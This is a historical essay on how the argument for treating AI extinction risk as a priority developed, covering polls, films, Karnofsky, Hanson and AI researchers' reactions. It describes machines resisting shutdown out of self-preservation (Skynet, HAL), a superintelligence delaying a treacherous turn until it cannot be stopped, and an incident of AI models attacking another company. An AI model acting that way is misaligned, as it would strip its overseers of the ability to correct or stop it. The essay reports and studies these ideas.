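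Some explanations are more charitable than the title's "don't care". A voter may think politicians can't do anything about AI, or may tell a pollster that extinction is likely without having thought about it much. Ron Theusch, a truck driver from Minnesota, seems to fit the first description. In Boston 25 News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, he brings up *The Terminator*, "where the robots came back and killed everybody", and says people relate to it. He worries mainly that self-driving trucks will take his job, and says he can't do anything to control AI anyway. In the poll he was interviewed for, about 8 in 10 adults thought it extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers.

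Questions about daily life gave similar results. In April 2023, Rethink Priorities, a research group with ties to EA, asked 2,444 Americans how much they worried day to day about bad effects of AI on their lives or on society. According to AI Impacts' list, 8% said a lot or nearly all the time, and 71% said only a little or not at all. A month later, Fox News asked voters to describe their reaction to AI in their own words. The most common kind of answer, that AI was frightening or dangerous, came from only 16% of voters, and those who called it dangerous did not necessarily mean a machine takeover.

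Fiction probably made it easier for people to say yes when a pollster asked about the end of humanity, but there's little sign that it made them put the danger ahead of anything else.

### "Mere science fiction"

The films gave critics a reason to stop listening. A common objection was that Hollywood had invented the worry, and that screenwriters choose what is entertaining over what technology can do. Hollywood did not invent it, since Wiener and Good made their arguments long before *The Terminator*. But the objection was effective because it let critics avoid discussing the arguments.

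For years, advocates responded by distancing themselves from the films. In a 2018 interview, the podcaster Sam Harris called the idea that machines might spontaneously become malicious a "cartoon fear", and complained that critics kept treating it as the real argument. Yudkowsky, his guest, said that everyone on both sides was tired of journalists illustrating every article with the Terminator. In 2021 the journalist Kelsey Piper said on a podcast that "crazy sci-fi" had damaged work on AI risk, because people who imagined robots with a deep loathing for humanity naturally found the subject ridiculous. Matthews, the journalist who later took back his doubts about AI risk, wrote a Vox article with a headline saying that AI disaster "won't look like the Terminator".

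The EA Forum writer skluug collected these examples and argued that the distancing was a mistake. The essay's best point is that the critics of *The Terminator* had misremembered it. In the first film, Skynet decides that all people are a threat, and in the second it fights back when its operators panic and try to shut it down. Its motive is self-preservation rather than hatred, which is close to what Yudkowsky and others were worried about. Matthews had described Skynet as a machine that people built on purpose to slaughter humans. In a reply under the essay, a commenter who is apparently Matthews admits that he hasn't seen the film in a while.

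According to skluug, the basic case for worry is that we may build AI more powerful than ourselves and that it may not share our goals. The *Terminator* films contain both ideas, which make them plausible enough to enjoy. Telling people that AI risk is nothing like *The Terminator* is therefore somewhat dishonest, skluug argues. It also doesn't work, because the advocate must then describe machines killing everyone, and the listener wonders how that is different.

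The essay also gives an example of fiction helping. The philosopher Toby Ord has described how a comet hit Jupiter, the films *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon* followed, and work on defending the Earth from asteroids won lasting support from both American parties. But people had seen a real impact on the news before they saw the fictional ones, and there was nothing similar for AI until very recently. Ord was not optimistic about repeating the success with other risks.

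Nobody seems to have measured whether the comparison with *The Terminator* gains more listeners than it loses, and skluug claims no expertise. It may depend on the audience. A truck driver can use the film as a starting point, while a computer scientist who did the same in 2010 would have risked looking foolish to colleagues. The films gave sceptics a convenient phrase, but their main reason for doubt is older than any of these films. Hartree in 1946 and Samuel in 1960 dismissed talk of machines with minds of their own on the ground that a computer only does what it is told.

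### How a Johnny Depp film got the subject into the newspapers

*Transcendence*, a thriller about highly intelligent machines starring Johnny Depp, opened in American cinemas in April 2014. Four scientists used the occasion to write about the real prospect of such machines: the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, and the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Nobel laureate Frank Wilczek. Their article first appeared in the Huffington Post as *Transcending Complacency on Superintelligent Machines* (2014), timed to the film's first weekend. The better-known version, *Transcendence Looks at the Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Hawking, Russell and colleagues, 2014), ran in The Independent on 1 May. In it, they began with the film and granted that it was tempting to dismiss highly intelligent machines as "mere science fiction", but warned that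 doing so might be "our worst mistake in history".

They used the film and answered the usual objection in the same paragraph. They immediately cited real machines as evidence, including self-driving cars, the computer that had won *Jeopardy!*, and phone assistants. They ended by urging readers to ask what they could do now to improve the chances of gaining the benefits and avoiding the risks.

The film got the article into the newspapers, but its authors already had ties to the early risk community. When the article came out, Hawking, Russell and Tegmark all sat on the advisory board of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (University of Cambridge, 2014). The article said there was "little serious research" outside small non-profit institutes and named four, including MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute, which reprinted the passage. Films about dangerous machines had been coming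 out for decades, but by 2014 there were also famous scientists with an argument ready and institutes they could point to.

### What the films left out

The films contain more of the case for AI risk than its advocates used to admit. Machines do harm without malice in both *The Terminator* and *2001*, and the computer in *2001* kills to protect itself and its mission. But the films lack a reason to expect this of machines in general. Skynet sees people as a threat, but a viewer can attribute that to its being a military computer in a thriller. Omohundro later gave a reason that would apply even to a machine that runs a bottle factory.

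*The Terminator* also does little to explain how a machine comes to have the wrong goal. Nobody in it gives Skynet a sensible-sounding instruction that turns out to mean something terrible. That idea was in Wiener's lecture and in Williamson's story about over-protective robots, but neither reached as large an audience as the film. Without it, viewers may conclude that we should keep computers away from nuclear weapons, which is good advice and easy to understand. Accepting Wiener's point means worrying about machines that people build for harmless purposes, and working out how to state a purpose correctly, which nobody knew how to do.

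The films are most misleading about control. Skynet is supposed to be a new order of intelligence, yet it never does anything very clever, and humans with guns hold their own against it for years. As skluug points out, there would be no film if they didn't stand a chance. So audiences learned that people might lose control of a machine and then fight to get it back. The later argument for AI risk is that there may be no fight, because a much more intelligent machine could delay its treacherous turn until nobody could stop it. Anyone who expects a fair fight can reasonably leave the problem until machines start misbehaving. The case for working on it decades early depends on people being unable to regain control once they lose it.

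The claim that people had already learned all this from films is therefore about half right. Films had shown nearly everyone machines turning on us, with a believable motive, so the early risk community deserves little credit for pointing out that this might happen. But films gave people hardly any reason to think that the problem would be hard to solve, or that anyone should start working on it in 2000.

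## Does the power of intelligence by itself make AI the first priority?

Defenders of the default claim can point to the power that intelligence gave humans over other animals, as well as to films. Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who helped to create Skype and later funded a good deal of work on AI risk, argued roughly this way in a phone call in May 2011. In Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), the edited transcript of the call, he called it "obvious that intelligence is highly explosive", since human intelligence has disrupted the whole planet in about 100,000 years. He found it hard to imagine that people could build machines as far above us as we are above insects and leave the world much as it was. He thought this put the burden of proof on anyone who believed that early work on the danger could not be useful.

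Earlier in the call, however, Tallinn had said that the Singularity Institute's most important contribution by far was pointing out the problem. It was the first group to bring it to his attention, and the AI developers he had talked to weren't necessarily aware of it. So even though he had been programming for most of his life, the danger seemed obvious to him in 2011 only after somebody had explained it.

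### The argument in five steps

The power of intelligence is only the start of a case for making AI the first priority. The full argument has at least five steps:

1. Humans dominate other species because of their intelligence.
2. Machines can become more intelligent than humans.
3. This may happen soon enough to matter to people who are deciding what to do now.
4. Such machines would by default be hard to control, and could do enormous harm.
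5. Work on the problem now helps more than waiting, and more than work on other dangers.

Hardly anyone disputes that humans owe their position to intelligence, though our power over other animals also owes a lot to language, tools and large numbers of people working together. A single clever human alone in the wilderness dominates very little. It is also hard to see why machines could never overtake us, because brains are physical objects that evolved without a designer, and nothing suggests that greater intelligence is impossible. Yudkowsky begins his website's introduction to the issue with these two points. He writes that humans have been the smartest minds around since our species appeared, and that technology will break that limit "very shortly – on a historical scale".

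The phrase about the historical scale contains an implicit forecast. On that scale, "shortly" could mean 20 years or 300, and a donor in 2005 would want to know which. Whether people could control such machines is a separate question that depends on engineering and on the machines' goals. To accept that work should start now, someone also needs a view about what researchers could achieve before the machines exist and what the same money could do elsewhere. The power of intelligence makes these questions more important but doesn't answer them.

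The argument doesn't require a catastrophe to be likely, but the chance can't be vanishingly small. Tallinn put the chance of dying in an AI disaster "in double digits", and one in ten would be enough. Some supporters told Holden Karnofsky, the other main speaker on the call, that the Singularity Institute would be a good investment even at a tiny probability of success, because its goal was so important. Karnofsky rejected this, and noted that the most prominent people associated with the Institute, including Yudkowsky, rejected it too. The argument therefore needs a substantial probability at each step, and at least one well-informed person has disagreed with each step.

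### Stopping at the date, or at the danger

Somebody can accept that intelligence is powerful and still not make AI the first priority, because they think superintelligent AI is far off. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson argued this in *The Singularity Is Far* (2008), a response to Ray Kurzweil, who had predicted that AI and other technologies would let people transcend biology by about 2045. Aaronson granted that superintelligent AIs might exist in a century, but he thought this less likely than people commonly supposed, and no reason to neglect war, poverty, disease and climate change. The AI researcher Andrew Ng later made a similar argument, comparing worry about AI risk to worry about overpopulation on Mars.

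Moravec, the roboticist who wanted to hurry towards intelligent machines, had no such doubts about the date. In *Rise of the Robots* he expected a freely moving machine with the intellect of a human by 2040. He also expected machines to replace us, but he did not regard this as a disaster, because they would "share our goals and values" (*Robot*, 1999). Elon University's *Superhumanism* quotes him as saying that crafting the machines, and the corporate laws that control them, would be the most important thing humanity ever does. He expected the best minds of the twenty-first century to work on those laws. This is close to the priority on AI risk, except that Moravec was confident the job would go well.

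Yudkowsky, who did more than anyone to start the early risk community, at first took the power of intelligence as a reason to build superintelligence quickly rather than to worry about it. In *Sites* (1996), a message announcing two new web pages, he wrote at 17 that the interim meaning of life was to "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" By the Singularity he meant the creation of intelligence greater than ours, and he assumed that it would be good. By his later reconstruction, he thought intelligence clearly had a lot to do with morality, because he had used his own intelligence to work out his ethics and because nobody can explain the prisoner's dilemma, a standard puzzle about cooperation, to a chimpanzee. He concluded that superintelligence must bring "supermorality". In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* he calls his view of morality at the time an embarrassing error.

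In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) proposed to develop a "seed AI", a program that would start out dumber than a human and set off Good's intelligence explosion by redesigning itself. He wanted it by 2010, preferably by 2005. Volunteers would write the core software in the open, companies would build an industry on it, and a nonprofit called the Singularity Institute would pay for the rest. He wanted supporters to oppose or evade any government attempt to regulate AI, and he thought some laws might force the project to move to Australia or, if necessary, China.

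The Institute opened in July 2000. Yudkowsky then added a note to the plan, writing that a private research team would now design the seed AI. So the early risk community's first organisation initially tried to build superintelligence quickly, and only later tried to make it safe.

In *That Tiny Note of Discord*, Yudkowsky says his doubts began with a question that seemed minor. In 2000 he believed he had proved that building a superintelligence was the right thing to do if anything was right at all. Then it occurred to him that even if life were meaningless and nothing was right, some people might still prefer that an AI not kill them. One of them was presumably Brian Atkins, who was paying for the Institute, and Yudkowsky felt he owed it to Atkins to cover that case. He set out to design a fallback morality, and so had to ask for the first time how a programmer would write a morality into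 a machine. He learned over several years how difficult this was.

Yudkowsky wrote this account years later as a lesson for readers, so he may have tidied it up. But his messages from the 1990s confirm his starting point. He cared about superintelligence more than almost anyone and had thought about it for years before he saw a problem with it. He didn't find the problem by thinking harder about how powerful intelligence is.

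### Karnofsky and the Singularity Institute

Karnofsky is the best-documented case of someone who accepted the danger of AI but doubted the work on it. In 2007 he co-founded GiveWell, which looks for the charities that do the most good with each donation, and first heard about AI risk. In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years* (2016), he recalls accepting from the start that extremely powerful AI was possible and might be among the most important developments in history, and seeing no particular reason to assume that its aims would match human values. In GiveWell (2010) he wrote that AI carried "enormous risks and upsides" and that it was a shame so many people laughed off the subject, but he did not think donors should give to the Singularity Institute.

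On the 2011 call he explained that trying to make AGI safe at that point was "a bit like trying to design Facebook before the Internet was in use". Tallinn compared the situation to defusing a bomb. Dario Amodei, who was also on the call and now runs Anthropic, replied that there might be no bomb, or that the actions people associated with defusing it might be the ones most likely to set it off. In Karnofsky's version, there was a bomb, nobody present knew anything about bombs, and a bomb squad might or might not be on its way. He thought people in that position should put their energy into something else.

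A year later he made the case at length. Karnofsky, in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), raised three main objections.

Karnofsky first argued that the Institute's own solution would probably fail, which made him more pessimistic on this point than the Institute itself. The Institute hoped to build a "Friendly" AI, a very powerful machine whose goals provably matched human values. He asked readers to imagine that the Institute believed it had succeeded, and that 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the proof. He still put the chance of a disastrous outcome above 90% if the Institute switched the machine on. The proof might rest on a wrong definition of safety, or the machine might have a flawed picture of the world, and nobody would have been able to experiment first.

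Karnofsky next objected that nobody needed to build such a machine. Google Maps works out the best route and displays it, and the driver decides what to do. He called this kind of software a tool. Both a tool and what he called an agent first calculate which action would best achieve some aim, given the available data. A tool then shows the user the result, while an agent carries out the action. If programmers can separate these two steps, they can leave out the second. He argued that a tool has no reason to deceive anyone, and that one as intelligent as an AGI could help people solve the remaining safety problems.

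Finally, he thought the Institute's scenario depended on too many uncertain things at once, in particular a sudden jump from ordinary software to AGI. Without a jump, people would spend years working with ever better specialised programs, and what they learned would make the Institute's early theories useless. The distinction between an intelligent machine and a friendly one might also never matter much, because programmers already judged a program like Apple's Siri by how helpful it was. He thought it more than 90% likely that the Institute's concept of friendly and unfriendly goals would turn out to be irrelevant or close to it.

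Readers immediately challenged the distinction between tools and agents. A system administrator commented that in his job, tools routinely became agents. He would write a program that answered a question, and once it did so reliably, he let it act with as little human input as possible. Another reader objected that a big, complicated plan is dangerous even if a human carries it out, because the human follows it without understanding it. AI companies now sell agents that act for their users, which supports the administrator's point.

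The three objections have different implications for how hard powerful AI is to control. If tools are easy to build and safe, powerful AI isn't hard to control by default. If even a proof checked by 100 experts would probably fail, control is extremely hard, and the doubt is about whether anyone can help. All three objections support the conclusion that paying the Institute to work on friendliness was a poor use of money. Karnofsky still called the wider cause of reducing extinction risks relatively promising, and suggested that donors who cared about it put money aside in a fund until better organisations appeared.

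By early 2015 he had changed his mind. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016), he writes that his most important question had always been why so few people with relevant expertise were worried. He had guessed that experts had strong counterarguments they weren't bothering to share. After moving to San Francisco in 2013, he met more people from the field and began to suspect that they had none. He had expected AI researchers to ignore or pan Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and its good reception surprised him. He also noticed that no AI researcher was making the argument about tools that he had made. He concluded that no field of experts on this danger existed. In 2016 he called AI risk an outstanding opportunity for philanthropy, and Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation he then led, took it up. According to 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities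 to make AI safer* (2025), he now works at Anthropic and believes humanity is handling the arrival of AGI about as badly as possible.

This history counts against the view that the priority followed easily from the idea. Karnofsky's job was to compare ways of doing good. He heard the argument from its main advocates and accepted its first steps at once, yet needed about eight years to accept the rest. Some of the delay probably came from distrust of the messengers rather than difficulty with the logic, since they had few credentials and, as he saw it, an inflated view of their own abilities. But most people who hear a simple argument for a startling conclusion reasonably suspect a hidden flaw, and finding out that there isn't one can take years.

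### Hanson's case for waiting

The economist Robin Hanson, who once shared a blog with Yudkowsky, has argued about AI risk since the early days and never accepted that early work was urgent. Hanson (2022), in *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, expects machines to displace humans from one task after another. He assumes this will go like earlier technological changes, with many competing suppliers whose products improve gradually and have similar abilities. He therefore expects that people will mostly deal with problems as they appear. If a taxi firm's scheduling AI stops sending cars to passengers, for example, the firm will notice and replace it.

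Hanson also considers larger failures, such as an AI that runs a company or an army and stops obeying its owners. He regards this as a coup, a problem the world has long experience with. In his view, losing control of a firm mainly hurts its owner, and where it might hurt bystanders, as with cars or nuclear plants, the law can require liability insurance. He also argues that engineers have usually needed to know a system in detail to control it, so money spent on analysis before those details exist is largely wasted. If invested instead, the money could fund far more analysis later. At an illustrative return of 5% a year, a dollar set aside in 2005 would have grown to about $2.65 by 2025.

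Hanson thinks early work makes sense only if AI progress is unusually "lumpy", with one team making a few great discoveries and leaping far ahead before anyone else can react. Yudkowsky believed something like this. Hanson is puzzled that many others reject that scenario and still want to work on AI risk immediately. Karnofsky has since conceded part of the point, saying that much of the case for planning ahead depends on the possibility that things will move faster than expected.

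There are other reasons to start early, however. If no field of experts existed, as Karnofsky concluded, somebody had to train them, and that takes years whatever the budget. And even if progress is gradual rather than a sudden leap, it can still outrun the institutions that are supposed to deal with it.

Some of Hanson's picture has held up so far. Several companies sell models of comparable ability, and no single AI has leapt ahead of all the rest. But when OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, one company's loss of control harmed another company. The damage was small enough for ordinary liability to cover, which is how Hanson would want to handle it. It is less clear whether liability works when the damage is too large for anyone to pay.

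Hanson doesn't mind small groups with small budgets exploring unlikely scenarios, but he objects when a large share of the people who care about the long-term future treat such a scenario as their default. The AI risk community was tiny before 2014, so the amount it spent is hard to fault by his standard.

### How many people would get to the end?

Suppose half of the people who reach each of the five steps accept it. Then about 3% (0.5⁵) accept the whole argument. If nine in ten accept each step, about 59% (0.9⁵) do. These figures are only illustrative, but they show that an argument can seem obvious at every step and still fail to convince about two people in five.

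Multiplying the shares is correct if each one counts only people who accepted all the earlier steps, but such shares are easy to misjudge. Someone who already believes that superintelligence is coming soon and will be hard to control is probably more willing than the average person to believe that work on it is urgent, so the later shares may be higher than they look. The result also depends on how many steps the argument is divided into. Ten steps that each keep nine in ten people leave only 35%, and a determined sceptic can always find more steps.

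There is little evidence on the shares. Nobody seems to have taken the same people through all five steps and recorded where they stopped. Zhang and Dafoe's survey suggests that the date was not the main obstacle for ordinary Americans, who expected powerful AI sooner than the experts did. The closest measure of the final step is that, among voters who expected extinction, about 7% made AI a top issue in 2026, which is much lower than one in two. But choosing an issue for an election isn't the same as judging where a donation or a career would do the most good.

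We also can't estimate a percentage from the people who stopped part-way, because they are famous for having written about the subject. But they do show that someone could know the earlier steps and still reject a later one.

### Why AI and not nanotechnology, plague or war?

In 2005, a person who wanted to work on the worst danger facing humanity had several candidates, most with better evidence than AI. Nuclear weapons had destroyed two cities, and governments still owned many thousands of them. Climate scientists had measured rising temperatures, and many countries had signed a treaty to cut emissions. The evidence on engineered pandemics included a 2001 report by Australian researchers who had added a single gene to mousepox and accidentally made a virus that killed even many vaccinated mice. Nobody had a comparable demonstration of a machine escaping human control.

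Nanotechnology, meaning machines that build things atom by atom, was as speculative as superintelligence and as easy to fear. If such machines could copy themselves, a careless or hostile user might destroy everything. In a widely read *Wired* essay, the computer scientist Bill Joy (2000) named robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology as threats to the human species. In *Re: Major Technologies* (1999), Yudkowsky thought that self-copying machines, or a nuclear war over nanotechnology, would most probably kill us, and this was his reason for hurrying to build AI first. In a 2002 paper on existential risks, Bostrom similarly ranked sudden ways for the world to end, roughly by probability, with the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first, nuclear war second and a badly programmed superintelligence fourth.

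The ranking was still unsettled in 2008, when the Future of Humanity Institute polled participants at a conference on global catastrophes in Oxford. Their median estimates of the chance of human extinction by 2100 were 5% from superintelligent AI, 5% from weapons based on nanotechnology, 2% from engineered pandemics and 1% from nuclear war. The poll was small and informal, but it is striking that AI was not clearly ahead even among people who had chosen to attend such a conference.

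The power of intelligence does not by itself make AI the first priority, because a machine that can build almost anything is obviously powerful too. Judged on power alone, nanotechnology would have been about as strong a candidate as AI, and people who chose it would have spent the following decades preparing for weapons that have not appeared.

Two further arguments favoured AI. One, made by a commenter on Karnofsky's 2012 post, was that success with AI would help with everything else. A superintelligence that did what people wanted could help prevent wars and pandemics, while a treaty on nuclear weapons would do nothing to make AI safe. This is a good argument, but a similar one had made the young Yudkowsky want to build superintelligence as fast as possible. It supports caution only for someone who already believes that superintelligence will be dangerous by default.

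The other argument was that AI risk was neglected. Thousands of scientists and officials already worked on climate change and nuclear weapons, so one more person would add little, whereas almost nobody worked on controlling advanced AI. Open Philanthropy weighs neglect alongside a problem's importance and how much progress people can make on it. AI scored very well on neglect and poorly on the prospects for progress. *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*, written years later to encourage readers to work on the problem, still calls it only "moderately tractable" and notes that assessments vary enormously. The prospects must have looked worse in 2005, when there were no advanced systems to study. A reasonable person who gave tractability more weight than neglect would have chosen pandemics, and Covid-19 would have made that choice look very good.

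### If people could see it in 1879

Another argument for the default claim is that people saw the danger so early. In 2025, readers on LessWrong argued about the 1879 chapter in which George Eliot's narrator fears that machines will crowd out humanity. One commenter reasoned that if people in the nineteenth century could state the core reasons for expecting disaster, those reasons can't depend deeply on technical facts about modern AI. Today's pessimists might then be relying on an old intuition about artificial minds, with the technical arguments added afterwards.

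Another reader responded with an analogy to flying machines. Leonardo da Vinci thought that people could build one, although he didn't really understand aerodynamics. That doesn't mean the Wright brothers lacked technical grounds for expecting their aeroplane to fly. Similarly, an old argument can show that a machine takeover is possible, while facts about how engineers build AI help us judge how probable it is.

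The first commenter accepted this distinction and said that his target was people who think disaster more likely than not. He imagined someone who puts the chance of disaster at 5% by abstract reasoning alone and raises it to 95% after studying modern AI. Most of that person's worry would come from the technical facts. Someone who would already have said 95% in the nineteenth century, by contrast, can't attribute much of their worry to those facts.

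Raising the probability of disaster from 5% to 95% takes a lot of evidence. The odds go from 1:19 to 19:1, so the evidence would have to be 361 times as likely in a world heading for disaster as in one that is not. Going from 5% to 50% takes a factor of only 19. Someone who claims to have moved from 5% to 95% because of how companies train their models should be able to point to very strong evidence. Thinking the danger is worth working on takes much less evidence, and may take none, since 5% is already a large chance of losing everything.

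Some readers had long believed that superintelligence would be dangerous whenever it came, and thought modern AI mainly meant it would come sooner. The commenter replied that an earlier date does not make disaster more likely unless the quicker method is also riskier. But that overlooks the time people need to prepare. If they need 30 years to learn how to control such machines, it matters a great deal whether they have 30 years or five.

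Karnofsky's change of mind is a counterexample to the inference. His stated reasons included progress in deep learning, which trains large networks on data, and in reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding its successes. He had assumed that tools would be easier to build than agents and that programmers could see how their software reached its answers. The new methods made both assumptions look doubtful. Eliot could not have known about these developments, and they helped change a sceptic's view of whether people could control advanced AI.

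The inference may still be right about people who made up their minds earlier, including most of the early risk community. They formed their views before deep learning took over the field, so they can't claim credit for having understood it. They also weren't just repeating Eliot, since by 2014 they had general arguments about machines' goals, such as Omohundro's. Those arguments were stronger than a Victorian intuition, but someone could fully understand them in 2012 and still keep his money in a fund, as Karnofsky did.

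## How did AI researchers respond when the case was put to them?

Karnofsky doubted the case for years, partly because few people with relevant expertise seemed worried. If the priority on AI risk followed easily from the idea, AI researchers should have been among the first to adopt it, since they knew more about intelligent machines than anyone else. Between 2008 and 2016, colleagues, journalists and pollsters asked many of them about the risk. Most who answered in public thought the danger too remote to deserve much attention, and some thought it silly.

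### Twenty-five experts at Asilomar

In 2007 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main professional society, elected Eric Horvitz of Microsoft president. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) reports that the society had until then given almost no attention to the social implications of its members' work. Horvitz had been friendly with I. J. Good and noticed that people outside the field were studying Good's paper on the ultraintelligent machine like a Bible. He thought researchers should find out whether they could prepare for a bad outcome, even if they considered such scenarios crazy.

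He commissioned a panel in 2008. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, including Andrew Ng, who later made the comparison with Mars, and Oren Etzioni, who later ran a poll on the subject. The participants discussed the matter by email and phone for several months, then met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where biologists had debated the hazards of genetic engineering in 1975.

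*AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) reports "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion and loss of control, which one of the panel's three groups considered. The group suggested that scientists explain to the public why they felt comfortable, and draw attention back to shorter-term problems. But the panel also wanted more research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems, and some members wanted a better definition of an intelligence explosion to help work out how likely it was.

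David McAllester, who led the long-term group, was less comfortable than most. He told The New Yorker that being 99% certain of safety for fifty years felt like hubris. Bart Selman, the panel's co-chair, remembered the general mood as "it's all academic—it's not going to happen."

The members were willing to prepare for some dangers that did not exist yet. Another group imagined viruses and worms that would learn about their victims and then do costly damage in secret. Horvitz and Selman knew of no such attack, but they reported a shared sense that researchers should start on defences before criminals launched one. The panel could see how existing programs might grow into that kind of malware, but not how they might grow into a superintelligence. Its chairs noted that AI scientists found the field's progress somewhat disappointing.

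### Overpopulation on Mars

By 2015 deep learning was breaking records in image and speech recognition, and Hawking, Musk and Bill Gates had warned about superintelligence. Reporters asked the people who built the systems whether they were worried too.

Ng was then chief scientist at Baidu, the Chinese search company. In February 2015 he told Splinter, for *The case against killer robots*, that he saw no "realistic path" to such a disaster from the technology he worked on. The following month he said that he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns* quotes him as saying that it might be a serious problem in hundreds of years, but "it's just not productive to work on that right now". He was still using the comparison a year later, according to *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take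 Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016). At a symposium between those dates, he used overpopulation on Alpha Centauri as his example instead, according to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk.

When Ng joked that worrying about AI risk was like worrying about overpopulation on Mars, he implicitly conceded that the risk could become real, since overpopulation would be a real problem if people lived there. He was disputing when the risk would arrive and whether anyone could do useful work on it so far ahead.

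Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI laboratory, had no doubt that intelligent machines would come. He called it "clearly a matter of time" in *Part 2 of the Interview with Yann LeCun* (Piatetsky, 2014). But in a Facebook post of February 2016 he wrote that an AI apocalypse was extremely unlikely, and would be decades away if there was any risk at all. He thought it would take a series of stupid engineering mistakes, like building a car with a 1,000-horsepower engine, no brakes and no way to turn it off. In *Reply to LeCun on AI safety*, Muehlhauser (2016) answered that people at MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute also thought the danger was probably decades away. He said they were worried about a machine that pursued a badly stated goal, and that nobody he knew was worried about a malevolent one.

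LeCun was milder elsewhere, saying that even a very unlikely and distant uprising deserved some thought and precautions. He compared this to the bioethics panels that preceded the wide use of genetic engineering.

In *Will Machines Eliminate Us?* (Knight, 2016), Yoshua Bengio, who led a large deep-learning group at the University of Montreal, said that people were grossly overestimating the field's progress. He said machines did improve themselves, but very slowly, from millions of examples, and only at specialised tasks. Still, when Knight asked whether it was important to think about the eventual consequences, Bengio said, "We ought to be talking about these things." He was more worried about military uses, manipulative advertising and lost jobs.

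Geoffrey Hinton, the third of the pioneers whom newspapers later called the godfathers of AI, expected AI to be misused but kept working on it. At a Royal Society meeting in London in 2015, The New Yorker's reporter heard him tell Bostrom that he expected AI "no sooner than 2070" and that governments would use it to terrorise people. When Bostrom asked why he was doing the research, Hinton said he could give the usual arguments, but the truth was that the prospect of discovery was too sweet. Asked whether people could control an AI, he said there was "not a good track record of less intelligent things controlling things of greater intelligence".

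All three had signed an open letter, published in January 2015, that called for research to keep AI "robust and beneficial". *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* (2015) lists Etzioni as a signatory too. The letter came out of a conference in Puerto Rico that the Future of Life Institute organised for about 70 people. Signing it is weak evidence that someone worried about losing control of AI, because the letter was mild and covered many subjects. Selman, who helped write it, said in Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) that a takeover was "not that big of a worry for us" and that studying superintelligence was a job for a few people.

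The last official statement of the period came from Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, or AI100, a project meant to report on the field every few years for a century. Horvitz (2014), in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, traces the project to his AAAI panel. Its first report, in 2016, found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind". As quoted in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100)*, the report added that nobody had built machines with their own long-term goals or was likely to in the near future. Several of its members, including Etzioni, had also sat on the AAAI panel, so the two reports are not fully independent evidence of what the field thought.

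### Inside a deep-learning group

David Krueger saw this debate as a student in Bengio's group, and published his recollections in 2026. He had thought human-level AI was probably at least a century away until late 2012, when watching Hinton's online course on neural networks convinced him it was more like a couple of decades. As far as he knows, he was only the second person to go into AI research largely because he was worried about human extinction.

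When Krueger arrived in Montreal in 2013, he expected that the experts either had good reasons not to worry, looked forward to AI replacing humanity, or hadn't thought about it. He found that they mostly hadn't thought about it, though he met a few people who welcomed the replacement. One evening over drinks, a fellow student asked what would happen once AI became superhuman. Krueger said that it would probably eat the Earth, and that after that it was hard to predict. Everyone looked at him as if he was crazy, and they seemed surprised that anybody had a view on the matter.

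The serious argument began after the publicity around Bostrom's book. Bengio went on Radio Canada to play down the danger, and sent the group a link to the broadcast along with an article that criticised coverage of the open letter. The article was evidently the one in Popular Science, because Krueger's reply quotes a correction that appears at the end of it, so the exchange must date from early 2015.

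In his reply he sided mostly with the alarmists. He pointed out that the research agenda published with the letter was darker in places than the article made it sound, and that one passage explained why a machine trying to finish a task would have reason to avoid being switched off. The thread had 66 replies, including 21 from Krueger and 11 from Bengio. Krueger remembers Bengio blaming the fears on too much science fiction. Sometime in those weeks Bengio also objected that whales have bigger brains than people but are not superintelligent.

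By Krueger's account, Bengio went fairly quickly from dismissing the worry to calling it valid and saying that a few people should probably think about it while everyone else dealt with more pressing problems. The wider field changed in a similar way. Researchers had openly mocked Krueger when he started, but by 2016 they were mostly polite, and a leading machine-learning conference had held a workshop on AI safety. When he told strangers at conferences that he was trying to stop AI from killing everyone, they would say that was cool and describe their own work on computer vision. Krueger felt they were treating him like a member of a cult and changing the subject to avoid hearing about his beliefs.

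This account is one man's memory of one laboratory, written a decade later, after he had spent that decade arguing for one side. He has already corrected it once, because he had placed Stuart Russell's first public warnings after Bostrom's book when they came before it. However, a comment he wrote in about 2016, under V_V's *Yoshua Bengio on AI progress, hype and risks* (2016), supports the main outline. He says there that he has spoken to Bengio about the issue several times and that Bengio, LeCun and Ng have all changed their views. He sounds more cheerful than in the memoir, perhaps because he still remembered the mockery and polite indifference seemed better by comparison, and he calls the change in the field's attitude "tremendous progress".

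### Etzioni's poll and the reply to it

Journalists tended to quote the same few famous researchers, whose views may not have been typical. Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, tried to survey a wider group. In March 2016 the AAAI sent a single question on his behalf to 193 of its fellows, researchers honoured for a long record of important work in the field. The question quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when we would achieve it.

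AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* reports that 80 fellows replied, a response rate of 41%. None chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years and 25% chose never. Etzioni published the results in MIT Technology Review that September, under a headline saying that experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity. He argued that anything more than 25 years away was beyond the foreseeable horizon.

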